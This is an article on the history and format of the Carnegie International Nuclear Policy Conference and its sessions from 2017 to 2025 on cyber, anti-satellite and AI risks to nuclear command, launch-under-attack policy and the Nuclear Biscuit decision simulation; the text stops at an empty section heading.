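# The Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference and its sessions on AI, cyber and space threats to nuclear command

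## What the conference is and how it works

The Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference is a meeting on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, held in Washington every two or three years and normally lasting two days. The Nuclear Policy Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910, organises it. The sessions cover nonproliferation (preventing more states from acquiring nuclear weapons), arms control, disarmament, deterrence, nuclear security and the nuclear power industry. Officials, researchers, company executives, journalists and students attend, and the organisers themselves call it NukeFest.

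Threats to the systems that control nuclear weapons have long been part of this agenda. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tentative Agenda* (2013) listed a panel called "Deterring Cyber and Space-Based Threats", with one speaker from the Russian Academy of Sciences and one from China's National Defense University.

### Origins and earlier names

The earliest edition with a firm date took place on January 30, 1995, when Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, spoke about the prospects for nonproliferation that year. *A Year of Decision* (Lake, 1995) contains the text of his speech. Other conferences followed in February 1996, under the title *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the Millennium* (Carnegie Endowment, 1996), and in June 1997. The 1997 programme (Carnegie Endowment, 1997) already resembles those of later conferences, with a keynote by a White House official, workshops during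 much of both days, and speakers who included officials from Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

The host in 1997 was Leonard Spector, known for documenting the secret trade in nuclear technology. Joseph Cirincione took over Carnegie's nonproliferation work in 1998 and set out to turn the conference into what Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) calls "the premier gathering of nuclear policy experts". The Corporation, a separate foundation also created by Andrew Carnegie, pays for part of the conference, so it has an interest in praising it. The speakers were certainly senior. The January 1999 agenda from Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1999), in *Repairing the Regime*, includes the US national security adviser, the energy secretary and the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry.

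By then the event was known as the Carnegie International Non-Proliferation Conference. More than 400 people attended in March 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *New Challenges in Asia and America* (2000). Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, gave a keynote in 2004 (IAEA, 2004). The conference still used the older name in 2009, as the Carnegie Endowment's *2009 Carnegie International Nonproliferation Conference* (2009) shows, but had its present name by 2011. That year it drew over 800 people and gave more room to the duties of the nuclear industry, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *2011 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2011). The added focus on industry fits the move from "nonproliferation" to the broader "nuclear policy".

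The conference's founding year is unclear, though it can be no later than 1995. In both the *2022 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (Carnegie Endowment, 2022) and the *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), the organisers wrote that people had been coming "for over 30 years". For the June 2027 meeting, in the *2027 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), they wrote "for over 40 years". A first meeting in 1986 would fit both descriptions. A conference in the mid-1980s is at least possible, since Spector had been running Carnegie's Non-Proliferation Project since 1984, according to the introduction to an interview, *Forcible Repentance* (1993). But the invitation to the 2019 edition, which survives in the *2019 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2019) from CSIS, another Washington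 think tank, referred to the approaching thirtieth anniversary. That would put the start around 1989 or 1990. Carnegie's own list of earlier editions, from 2000, goes back only to 1996 and leaves out even the meeting at which Lake spoke.

### Recent editions and attendance

Carnegie and its funders describe the conference as biennial, but it has not always kept to that schedule. It met in March 2017 and March 2019, went online in June 2021, returned to Washington in October 2022 and did not meet again until April 2025, thirty months later.

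The published attendance figure is best read as a rough size that has held steady for a decade, not an exact count. The Carnegie Endowment's *2013 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2013), *2017 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2017) and *2019 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2019) all give over 800 experts and officials from more than forty-five countries and international organisations. The 2013 text added "as in years past", and the 2019 figure appeared in the invitation, before anyone had arrived. The Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2021) again gives "over 800" for the online edition.

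In 2019 Carnegie ran a forecasting panel, a regular feature at the time, in which four experts and the audience estimated the odds of nuclear events over the next two years. Between 282 and 322 people answered each question through the conference app. The experts gave an average probability of 55 percent that the United States and Russia would extend New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The audience averaged 41 percent, though its answers varied widely. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021.

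Keynote speakers tend to be serving officials. Stephen Biegun, the US envoy for North Korea, and Adam Smith, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, spoke in 2019. The 2021 speakers included Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave keynotes in 2022 and 2025.

### The format, as of 2025

The April 2025 programme had six keynotes, twelve main panels and four side sessions, with up to three panels running at once. The main panels are the sessions that Carnegie itself puts on the programme. Each lasts an hour and usually has three or four speakers and a moderator, often a journalist. The printed descriptions are mostly questions, such as whether a limited nuclear war could stay limited, so the programmes are evidence of what the organisers thought worth asking but contain little about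 how anyone answered.

Outside organizations run the side sessions and choose their subjects and speakers. In 2025 these organizations were the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a Washington nonprofit), the French Institute of International Relations and the Center for Space Policy Strategy. The topic of a side session is therefore weaker evidence of Carnegie's own priorities than the topic of a main panel.

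Carnegie posts video of many sessions and has published transcripts for several editions. That openness sets the conference apart from unofficial dialogue, often called track two, in which experts and former officials of rival states talk without representing their governments. Some conversations at the conference are still off the record and don't appear in the programme. George Perkovich, a former director of the Nuclear Policy Program, told the Carnegie Corporation of New York that some participants never make it into a session: "they're in the hallways the entire time networking".

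Carnegie has run a Young Professionals Track with the conference since 2017, when it was a Sunday afternoon at the Endowment's offices. The Carnegie Endowment's *Young Professionals Track* (2017) lists an hour on the nuclear fuel cycle with a specialist from the Livermore weapons laboratory, an hour on ballistic missiles, and then policy discussions in small groups. A $25,000 grant supported the 2019 track, according to Love (2019), in *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. Carnegie chose participants for the online edition by lottery. By 2025 the track had its own full day, April 23, and was open to graduate students and people with fewer than five years' experience, at no charge beyond the conference fee. Participants played through a fictional crisis set during the war in Ukraine and practised an IAEA inspection with training kits. Carnegie's partners for the day were CSIS's Project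 on Nuclear Issues, the group Women of Color Advancing Peace, Security, and Conflict Transformation, and the reactor builder Westinghouse.

Each edition also includes the Thérèse Delpech Memorial Award, for service to nuclear policy outside government. Delpech, a strategist at the French Atomic Energy Commission, died in January 2012, and Carnegie created the prize for the 2013 conference. It recognises scholarship, mentoring, criticism of colleagues' drafts and network building. Two Carnegie staff members and three outsiders choose the winner, and current Carnegie employees cannot win. The first recipient was Linton Brooks, a former head of the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads. Rose Gottemoeller won the 2025 award, according to *Rose Gottemoeller Awarded the Thérèse Delpech Memorial Award* (2025) from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre. Her career shows how easily people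 in this field move in and out of government. She spoke at the 1999 conference as an Energy Department official, later ran Carnegie's Moscow centre, and then negotiated New START for the Obama administration.

### Fees and funders

Attending in person in 2025 cost $320 for students and retirees, $565 for academics and nonprofit staff, $675 for government employees and $1,540 for company employees. Watching online was free. Carnegie offered no discounts. In the registration notice for the *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Carnegie said that direct costs, excluding staff time, "significantly exceed" income from fees, exhibitors and grants, and that it covers the rest. It did not include accounts to support this. If 800 people paid the nonprofit rate, fees would total about $450,000.

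The Carnegie Endowment (2021) thanked two funders, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. MacArthur called the Endowment a grantee in *Nukefest Provides Forum to Discuss Most Pressing Nuclear Challenges*. The Corporation was also one of four funders in 1997. Its president, Louise Richardson, was a keynote speaker in 2025.

### How a nuclear command system works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. Governments keep most of the detail secret, and each builds its system around its own forces and doctrine. Saltini (2025) therefore warned in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that some speculation is unavoidable. Still, the broad sequence from detection to order is well understood, especially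 for the United States and Russia.

Early-warning satellites and radars detect missile launches and report them to decision-makers. Satellites see the heat of a rocket's engine soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon, and provide a second, independent reading. An anti-satellite weapon, which disables or destroys satellites, could remove the first reading and leave a country waiting for the radar. A cyber attack could do the same by blocking the satellite's data on its way to the ground or, worse, could insert false data showing a launch that never happened. AI could be used even before a launch, to search satellite images for signs that a rival is preparing to fire.

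Someone then has to work out whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. AI looks most tempting at this step because the volume of sensor data keeps growing and the time to sort it does not. Saltini described software that would vet possible launches before anyone alerts political leaders, and perhaps tell one kind of attack from another. Cold War warning systems already used automation, but they followed fixed rules, passed information up to human officers and left the judgement to them. Systems based on deep learning, which find their own patterns in data, can cope with messier inputs, but they can also report a threat that is not there or miss one that is. An officer with only a few minutes may be unable to find out why the software reached its answer. Saltini was writing in February 2025 and judged the models of that time too unreliable for such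 work, a verdict that may not apply to later ones. The difficulty of checking an answer quickly depends less on which generation of software is used.

If the warning holds up, it goes to the head of state. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and detection and assessment have used up part of that. The leader may have to decide whether to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands. The argument for keeping this option is that an enemy who expects it has less hope of destroying the missiles on the ground, but a leader who acts on a false warning starts a nuclear war. AI would probably be used here for decision support, with software sorting data or suggesting options while a human makes the decision. Human control may mean little if the person simply accepts the software's suggestions, and Saltini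 saw a danger in operators trusting the machine either too much or too little. A cyber attack at this point could give the leader and advisers the same false information. It could also cut the leader off from them, as could the loss of a satellite.

A launch order must reach the crews of submarines, missile silos and bombers, who check that it is genuine before they act. It travels by several routes, including satellite links. The organisers of the space side session in 2025 called missile warning and strategic satellite communications the "two core pillars" of nuclear command in space. Losing a satellite link, or finding malicious code in a ground network, might not stop an order, because other routes exist. But it could convince a leader that the country is losing its ability to retaliate, which would be a reason to decide sooner. AI plays a smaller part in transmission, although there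 is a precedent in the rule-based software that Cold War militaries used to plan the logistics of launch orders.

Much of this equipment is dual-use, meaning that the same satellite, radar or network serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Suppose that in a conventional war, one side disables a communications satellite to disrupt the other's troops and ships, but the satellite also carries nuclear orders. The side that loses it cannot tell from the damage alone whether the attacker wanted an advantage in the conventional fighting or was preparing a nuclear strike. If it assumes the worst and readies its own nuclear forces, the result is inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side reads the other's action as more threatening than it was meant to be. A main panel in 2019 discussed command-system vulnerabilities of this kind.

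Governments have so far addressed the AI part of the problem mainly by promising human control, though their wording varies. Saltini noted that France, Britain and the United States, in a paper for the 2020 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, committed to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read literally, the first promise also covers detection and assessment, where software shapes what the leader will see, while the second covers only the decision itself. Neither promise includes a simple way for rivals to verify compliance.

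## Cyber and anti-satellite threats to nuclear command: the 2017 and 2019 conferences

### The 2017 sessions

Threats to command systems were a small part of the conference of March 20 and 21, 2017. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was nearing its fiftieth anniversary, and the Carnegie Endowment built much of the programme around the treaty's articles. *Bridging the Gap* (2017), a page from the Carnegie Moscow Center, Carnegie's former Russian branch, lists five plenaries and nine smaller sessions that ran three at a time. One of the nine, "Cyber Weapons and Strategic Stability", ran at the same time as sessions on nuclear inspections and on countries outside the treaty.

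The organisers started from the common assumption that cyber operations against civilian infrastructure, armed forces or command systems could escalate a conflict, in extreme cases to nuclear use. In the description, which the Carnegie Moscow Center also posted, they asked how to prevent and deter attacks on command systems. Four months after the 2016 US presidential election, they also asked whether deterrence theories developed for nuclear weapons could help in cyberspace or against election interference.

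Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief who then led the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), moderated. The speakers were David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency; Emily Goldman, who ran a strategy group serving US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency; and Xu Manshu of the Chinese military's National Defense University. The programme does not include their answers, but the later work of two of them suggests how much their governments disagreed. Goldman's group wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision, according to her Carnegie Endowment biography. The document called for continuous action against adversaries in cyberspace, an approach now known as persistent engagement. Xu helped to write a joint US-Chinese study of cyber threats to nuclear command. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reported that China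 viewed the new approach with alarm, as a move from restraint to daily confrontation.

The other relevant session in 2017 was "Deterrence Challenges: New Tensions, New Leaders, and New Technologies". Elaine Bunn, a former Pentagon official, moderated, and the speakers included the political scientist Charles Glaser and Tong Zhao of Carnegie's Beijing centre. The description on the Carnegie Moscow Center's site lists technology third, after territorial disputes and assertive leaders who had never been through a nuclear crisis. The organisers mentioned unmanned and "non-kinetic" systems, a term that covers cyber attacks and jamming, but named no particular technology. They asked how to keep all these trends from ending in war, which is too broad a question to show how much they worried about command systems. *Cyber and Space Weapons Are Making Nuclear Deterrence Trickier*, published in November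 2017 by Flournoy's think tank, CNAS, was more specific. It described a growing possibility that advances in cyber and space weapons could lead to rapid, unintended escalation between the United States and Russia.

### The command-and-control panel of 2019

By March 2019 the subject had its own main panel, "Command-and-Control Vulnerability: Are There Solutions to a Growing Problem?" Erin Simpson of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman moderated. The speakers were Lyu Jinghua, a Chinese visiting scholar at Carnegie; Sergey Rogov of the Russian Academy of Sciences; and Heather Williams of King's College London. Related questions appeared in the Carnegie Endowment's descriptions of three other main panels, two on relations between the United States and Russia and one on using nuclear threats to deter non-nuclear attacks.

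The panel's premise, as described on the Carnegie Moscow Center's site, was that command systems may now be more vulnerable than the weapons they control. During the Cold War, an enemy generally needed nuclear weapons to attack command systems, according to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Now cyber and anti-satellite weapons can disrupt them, and a precise conventional missile can destroy a radar or a command post. The same article predicted that the United States, once it had retired its older systems, would depend on only six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup.

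A state that fears such attacks can make its command system more resilient, or it can threaten to answer them with nuclear weapons. A rival may find either measure threatening. A command system that can survive an attack would also help a state that planned to strike first and then survive the retaliation. A nuclear threat meant to protect satellites gives a government one more reason to use nuclear weapons, and the rival has to plan for the possibility that the threat is sincere. The organisers asked whether rivals might misread both measures as aggressive, and whether states could manage the risks together.

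Tabitha Sanders (2019), in *What Keeps Nuclear Analysts up at Night?*, a report for the news site RealClearDefense, described a comment by Austin Long, a nuclear policy adviser to the US Joint Staff who spoke on the panel about non-nuclear threats. Long thought a direct attack on a command system was fairly unlikely, but that it might be the one non-nuclear attack a state would answer with nuclear weapons.

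### How the loss of one satellite could lead to escalation

James Acton, co-director of the Nuclear Policy Program, had already worked out in detail how a conventional war could escalate in this way. In a Carnegie Endowment (2018) text, he called a command system "entangled" with non-nuclear weapons if it is dual-use or if such weapons can reach it. Many satellites, radars and transmitters meet both conditions. In *International Security*, Acton (2018) named two ways attacks on them could lead to nuclear use, "misinterpreted warning" and the "damage-limitation window". An attack on an early-warning satellite can illustrate both.

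Suppose China is fighting a conventional war with the United States in the western Pacific and firing conventional ballistic missiles at American air bases. American early-warning satellites detect each launch and alert the missile defences around the bases. China disables one of the satellites so that more of its missiles get through.

Chinese commanders see this as an ordinary act of war. They have no plan to use nuclear weapons and may think Washington knows it. Levite and colleagues found Chinese experts reasoning in much the same way about cyber operations. These experts reasoned that because China's arsenal is too small to disarm the United States, the Americans must understand that China is not trying to do so.

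But the satellite was also meant to give the first warning of a nuclear attack. American officials might conclude that China was blinding them before a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning." Even if they guessed the motive correctly, the United States would have fewer satellites and be worse at tracking and shooting down nuclear missiles if China fired them later. Some advisers may want to act while the country can still limit the damage of a nuclear war, a shrinking period known as the "damage-limitation window."

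Now suppose the president puts nuclear bombers on alert and orders conventional strikes on Chinese missile bases. China may control its conventional and nuclear missiles through a shared command system, according to Levite and colleagues. An attack on the conventional missiles could therefore cut China's leaders off from the nuclear ones just as American nuclear forces are going on alert. China's leaders could reasonably fear losing their ability to retaliate, and both governments would then have reason to prepare for a nuclear war that neither wanted.

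A country that lost one satellite out of six would have good reasons to stay calm. It would not be blind, and its ground radars would still be working. *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, in The National Interest, points out that American officials know a Chinese first strike could not prevent massive retaliation. It would therefore be odd for them to assume a nuclear motive. Acton accepted that the reaction would depend partly on context, such as whether the attacker had put its nuclear forces on alert.

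Entanglement dates back at least to the Cold War, when states placed nuclear and conventional systems together (Peczeli and Bahney 2021). No nuclear war followed, but this is only limited reassurance, because if an attacker needed nuclear weapons to reach those systems, it had little reason to hit them for a conventional advantage alone. Acton expected the temptation to grow. In the Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse*, he noted that early-warning systems might be able to track new long-range hypersonic gliders, which would give an attacker another reason to disable those systems. The argument convincingly shows that such an attack would put leaders under pressure, but nobody can say how often they would give in to it, because no two nuclear powers have fought a war of this kind.

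A cyber attack would be harder to interpret than a broken satellite. An intruder who gets into a network to spy can usually use the same access to do damage, and the defenders may not be able to tell which the intruder intends. *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) argues that cyber warfare makes a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear without anyone intending it.

### Lyu's argument about strength and secrecy

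In Sanders's account of the 2019 panel, Lyu described the irony that nuclear deterrence works only when a state makes clear how powerful its system is, while cybersecurity works best when a state hides the extent of its capabilities.

This is too simple as a general rule. China has traditionally treated ambiguity about its capabilities as a way to offset American advantages, since an enemy that cannot count or find a small force cannot be sure of destroying it. The United States acknowledges that it has offensive cyber weapons and discusses some of its doctrine for using them. A state can also test a missile in view of its rivals and keep its software secret.

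Lyu's point is much stronger for the command system itself. Jon Lindsay argued in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the credibility of a nuclear threat depends on the chance that the networks behind it will deliver the order to retaliate. The best proof that the order would get through is a full account of the networks and their backups, but an attacker wants that same information. A successful intruder has a similar difficulty. Having secretly broken into a rival's network, it may stand firm in a crisis because it expects to block the launch order, while the rival, unaware of the break-in, stands firm too. If the intruder reveals the break-in to make the rival back down, the rival can repair the weakness.

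Williams argued on the same panel that all nuclear states are vulnerable to misperception and need to accept some transparency. Governments could follow that advice despite Lyu's objection if they chose carefully what to disclose. For example, they could explain who has to approve a cyber operation without describing any networks.

### Remedies and the objections to them

The 2021 study by Levite and colleagues is the most detailed answer to the panel's question about solutions. It came out of unofficial dialogue between Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Its authors, who include Lyu from the 2019 panel and Xu from the 2017 session, consulted current and former government experts. The project held a working group meeting in Washington on March 20, 2017, the day the conference opened, though neither foreword mentions the conference. U.S.-Chinese relations worsened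 during the four years of work.

Both teams saw some value in tougher command systems. They distinguished between robustness, which means isolating and hardening a system so that attacks fail, and resilience, which means recovering quickly through backup channels and power supplies. Chinese participants accepted isolation, backups and safer supply chains but objected to improvements that might also weaken the other side's nuclear forces. China suspects that the American modernisation programme includes such improvements. The 2019 organisers were therefore right to expect that some defensive measures would look aggressive, although simple ones such as backup generators are unlikely to cause alarm.

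The United States has announced that it would consider any means at its disposal in response to cyber aggression, which could include a nuclear response to an attack on its command system. Levite and colleagues accepted that this might deter attackers. But other countries worry that Washington could retaliate before it was sure who was responsible, so they might break into American nuclear networks to look for signs of a coming strike. The threat could therefore provoke the kind of intrusion it was meant to prevent.

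The study's most ambitious proposal was a promise not to intrude into the core of each other's nuclear command systems. The two governments could agree on a general list of forbidden targets, or each could name its own. If they preferred to reveal nothing in advance, a state that found an intruder could notify the suspected government and expect it to withdraw. Chinese experts generally liked the idea. American experts thought it unwise or impractical, because they expected that China would start any war and did not want to give up a way to limit its missile attacks. They also doubted that China would keep such a promise, and neither side would have a good way to check. The split makes sense because Chinese experts believe their country is weaker in cyberspace and would have less to give up.

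A narrower promise would protect only satellites used for early warning and other strategic purposes. Governments would not have to reveal where their nuclear command systems begin and end, or which satellites are dual-use. The promise could allow jamming, which interrupts a signal, but ban spoofing, which replaces it with a false one and could create the appearance of an attack. This would help in the satellite example, but a country at war would have to leave alone a satellite that is helping the enemy shoot down its missiles. The United States also seeks superiority in space, which Russia and China are trying to prevent.

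At the 2019 conference, Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned of false signals, mistaken launches and interference by third parties. Jessica Rogers, an intern at the initiative, wrote an account of the session. Both teams in the US-Chinese study agreed that third parties were extremely destabilising. One precedent was the cyber attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which Russian hackers planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. The American experts favoured a commitment by each government to control hackers who work for it or operate from its territory. The Chinese experts doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time.

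Nunn wanted Presidents Trump and Putin to order their military leaders to find ways to give the two presidents more time to decide on a launch, and he valued this above any arms control agreement. But the United States was leaving the treaty that banned ground-based intermediate-range missiles, and Nunn warned that such missiles in Europe would leave Russia with even less time.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would be expensive, and the American military has been combining them instead. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control project is linking sensors and communications across all the services, and defence officials expected it to be "intertwined" with nuclear command.

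A government could adopt the study's most practical proposals alone and in secret, without having to trust its rivals. It could require top-level approval for any cyber operation against nuclear command systems, and have specialists assess beforehand whether malicious code might spread beyond its target. American experts also suggested classified studies and simulated crises in which cyber operators and nuclear planners work through the consequences together. The two groups normally work in separate, secretive organisations, so a cyber operator may not know that a network has a nuclear role. These measures would reassure a rival only if the rival heard about them.

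Even discussing the proposals was difficult. American officials wanted to build trust through concrete steps, while Chinese officials wanted trust first. The two militaries set up a working group on cyber security in 2013, but it collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese officers.

### AI at the 2019 conference

In 2019, the organisers did not mention AI in any of the main panel descriptions. They referred to it only in the description of a side session on how private researchers monitor nonproliferation agreements, where they mentioned machine learning as a way to analyse trade data and satellite images. The full description is on the Carnegie Endowment's event page.

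Sanders nonetheless listed AI among the top concerns of the conference and called emerging technologies, namely AI and cybersecurity, a recurring theme. The report offers little evidence for this about AI, since Sanders quoted no speaker on it and the passage on command systems deals only with cyber attacks and human error. Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, also published an account of the conference. *Five Key Takeaways from “Nuke Fest” 2019* (2019) mentions neither AI nor command systems, and gives more attention to the state of US-Russian relations and the influence of Twitter. AI probably did come up in discussion in 2019, but Carnegie was not yet building sessions around it.

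Two years later, a long study by Levite and colleagues discussed AI in a few paragraphs. They expected AI to make command systems harder for their own operators to understand. A malfunction would then be easier to mistake for a cyber attack, or could produce a false warning of incoming missiles. They also warned that a state that no longer trusted its command system because of cyber threats might hand more of the analysis and decision-making to AI, or give local commanders the authority to launch.

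## New technologies, launch decisions, space and AI: the conferences of 2021 to 2027

### Treaties, transparency and norms in 2021

The online conference of June 22 to 24, 2021 had only four panels, one of which was "New Technologies and the Future of Arms Control". Jane Vaynman of Temple University moderated. Heather Williams, who had moved to MIT since speaking on the command-and-control panel two years earlier, spoke alongside Andrey Baklitskiy of MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, and Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing.

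The organisers had two kinds of technology in mind. The first, hypersonic missiles and nuclear-powered propulsion, offers a state new ways around its enemy's defences. The second, advanced non-nuclear weapons, threatens nuclear forces and the "enabling capabilities" behind them, a phrase broad enough to include satellites and command networks. Russia, at least, sees the two as linked. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi wrote in a Carnegie report that Russia thinks the United States wants precision conventional weapons and missile defences to undermine the Russian deterrent, and that Russia has developed new strategic weapons in response. A treaty that limited only the new Russian missiles would not address the concern about US weapons and defences that led Russia to develop them.

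The organisers asked whether nuclear-armed states could best manage these developments through treaties, transparency and confidence building, or norms of behaviour. Treaties work best on things that inspectors can count. New START limited deployed long-range weapons, and a similar treaty could cover a hypersonic glider on a long-range missile. But nobody can count malicious code, and a state that showed its code to inspectors would make it useless.

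Transparency, such as telling a rival about a missile test in advance, removes some surprises without limiting what states can build. It can also make them less secure. In 2021, one discussion group for young professionals discussed the concern that on-site inspections might reveal enough about an arsenal to endanger it in a later war. Lyu had raised much the same concern about computer networks in 2019.

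A norm limits what a state does with a weapon without restricting the weapon itself. One example is the promise not to intrude into nuclear command networks, which Levite and colleagues proposed that year. Norms are probably the most realistic of the three for cyber and anti-satellite threats, because so many of the tools also have peaceful uses. For example, a satellite that can approach another one to repair it can also damage it. The weakness of a norm about wartime conduct is that its real test comes during a war, when a government may have the most to gain from breaking it.

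The United States and Russia began talks on what might follow New START, which had been extended only until 2026. Russia invaded Ukraine before the talks produced an agreement.

### The Nuclear Biscuit and the 2022 panel

The war was the main subject when the conference met in Washington in October 2022. One panel on technology dealt with new missiles and other delivery systems. Another, "Tick, Tick, Boom? Presidential Decision-making in a Nuclear Attack", was about the person at the top of the command system. The Carnegie Endowment listed its speakers as Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist; Christopher Ford, a former State Department official; and Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University. Susan Glasser of the *New Yorker* moderated.

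The panel opened with a showing of *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation by Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH. A "biscuit" is the card with the codes that an American president uses to prove their identity when ordering a nuclear strike.

Weiner explained in an interview with Riles that participants put on a headset and take the oath of office as president. They soon learn that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States. They receive reports, talk to advisers and have about fifteen minutes to decide what to do. In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) described sitting at the president's desk in the Oval Office while people shouted through an earpiece and from screens. Three sheets of paper on the desk set out the choices. The mildest would kill at least five million people and the most extensive up to 45 million.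 Kütt told Borger that most people had picked an option that escalated the war.

The time limit comes from the missiles' half-hour flight. A president who has not decided by the time they land can no longer launch the American ground-based missiles they were aimed at. IFSH's *Munich Security Conference* describes this dilemma.

*The Nuclear Biscuit* is also a research project. Both designers were visiting researchers at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which reported that they collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington. They ran one experiment and two "controlled observations", recorded what participants did in the headset, and interviewed them afterwards. American nuclear planning assumes that a president would decide rationally during an incoming attack. In a seminar announcement, the program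 said the results cast doubt on how far any president would do so.

The summary gives no figures to support this large conclusion. The Princeton programme expected results in 2024. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the *Nuclear Biscuit* transcripts with a data archive in April 2025 and asked it to withhold them until December. The archive's entry lists no related publication. The audience in October 2022 therefore saw a vivid demonstration a year after the data collection, but had no published findings to compare it with.

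The demonstration has impressed people. Richard Burt, a former American arms control negotiator, tried it at the Munich Security Conference in 2020 and said that "you walk into that simulation and come out a changed person". In January 2022 Weiner and Kütt took it to Capitol Hill, where members of both parties and more than thirty senior staff tried it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. But a simulation can be frightening without being accurate, and its designers chose which options to present. Their main funder, Global Zero, campaigns against the policy the simulation portrays. The organisers of the 2022 panel were right to put the question of its realism first.

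### How the list of options affects the choice

Later survey research provides firmer evidence on one part of the simulation, the sheets of paper. Weiner ran a survey experiment to test whether people would behave differently if the list of options included not launching. A president can always refuse to launch, but advisers may not point this out, and a frightened person may not think of it. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in August 2025 that more people declined to launch when the list contained that option. Those who switched tended to be people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Without an explicit option to hold back, most people chose some form of retaliation, according to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*.

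Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Daniel Post, a former adviser on nuclear strikes at US Strategic Command, found that a longer list of options can also make people more willing to choose a nuclear strike. They built on a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved of a strike that killed 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 percent approved of one that killed two million. When Slovic, Post and colleagues offered both strikes together, along with the option of not striking, more people chose the smaller strike, including some who had rejected it when it was the only strike on offer. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes how it can make an otherwise unacceptable option attractive.

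The participants were members of the public answering questions at their leisure, and in the Iranian scenario no missiles were heading for the United States. A president would have professional advisers and far more at stake. Still, an effect this common in ordinary decisions probably wouldn't disappear under extreme stress. Weiner wants every briefing to present the option of not launching as prominently as the strikes, which would take almost no effort.

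The same evidence matters for AI decision support, although the 2022 organisers did not raise it. Software that suggests options to a president leaves the decision with a human, as several governments have promised, but it also determines which options are on the list. A program that left out the option of waiting, or added a very destructive plan beside a moderate one, could change what the president chooses.

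### Launch under attack: the arguments

The 2022 panel's larger question was whether Russia and the United States should keep, modify or scrap their options for launching under attack.

Supporters of keeping the option to launch quickly argue that it makes missile silos, which are fixed and which an enemy can find, a less tempting target. They can add that an attack might also kill the president or cut the links to the forces, so waiting could leave nobody able to order retaliation. This argument is stronger for Russia, which relies more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States does.

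Opponents reply that American submarines at sea would survive the attack. A president who waited would lose missiles in silos but could still retaliate on an enormous scale, and an attacker knows this. Waiting also guards against a false warning. In November 1979, training data got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and made it look as if a full-scale Soviet attack was under way. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of an attack. A hacker who inserted false data might try to fool those sensors as well.

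Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* makes the most sweeping case against launching on warning. Derek Johnson, the group's director at the time, wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, end the practice of launching on warning and eventually give up its land-based missiles. The promise alone would not prevent a launch on a false warning, because the president would believe that the enemy had already fired. Giving up the land-based missiles would remove the pressure to launch them before an incoming strike destroys them, but it would also leave an attacker with far fewer targets and make the United States more dependent on its submarines and bombers.

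A government could also keep the ability to launch quickly while planning to wait. An attacker would still have to consider that its missiles might hit empty silos, so most of the deterrent effect would remain. But military plans and rehearsals shape the options advisers give a president, and a private intention to wait might not hold through fifteen minutes of intense pressure. For the United States, which has its submarines, the case against relying on launch under attack looks stronger than the case for it, but Russia would be giving up more.

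### Changes to command satellites in the 2025 side session

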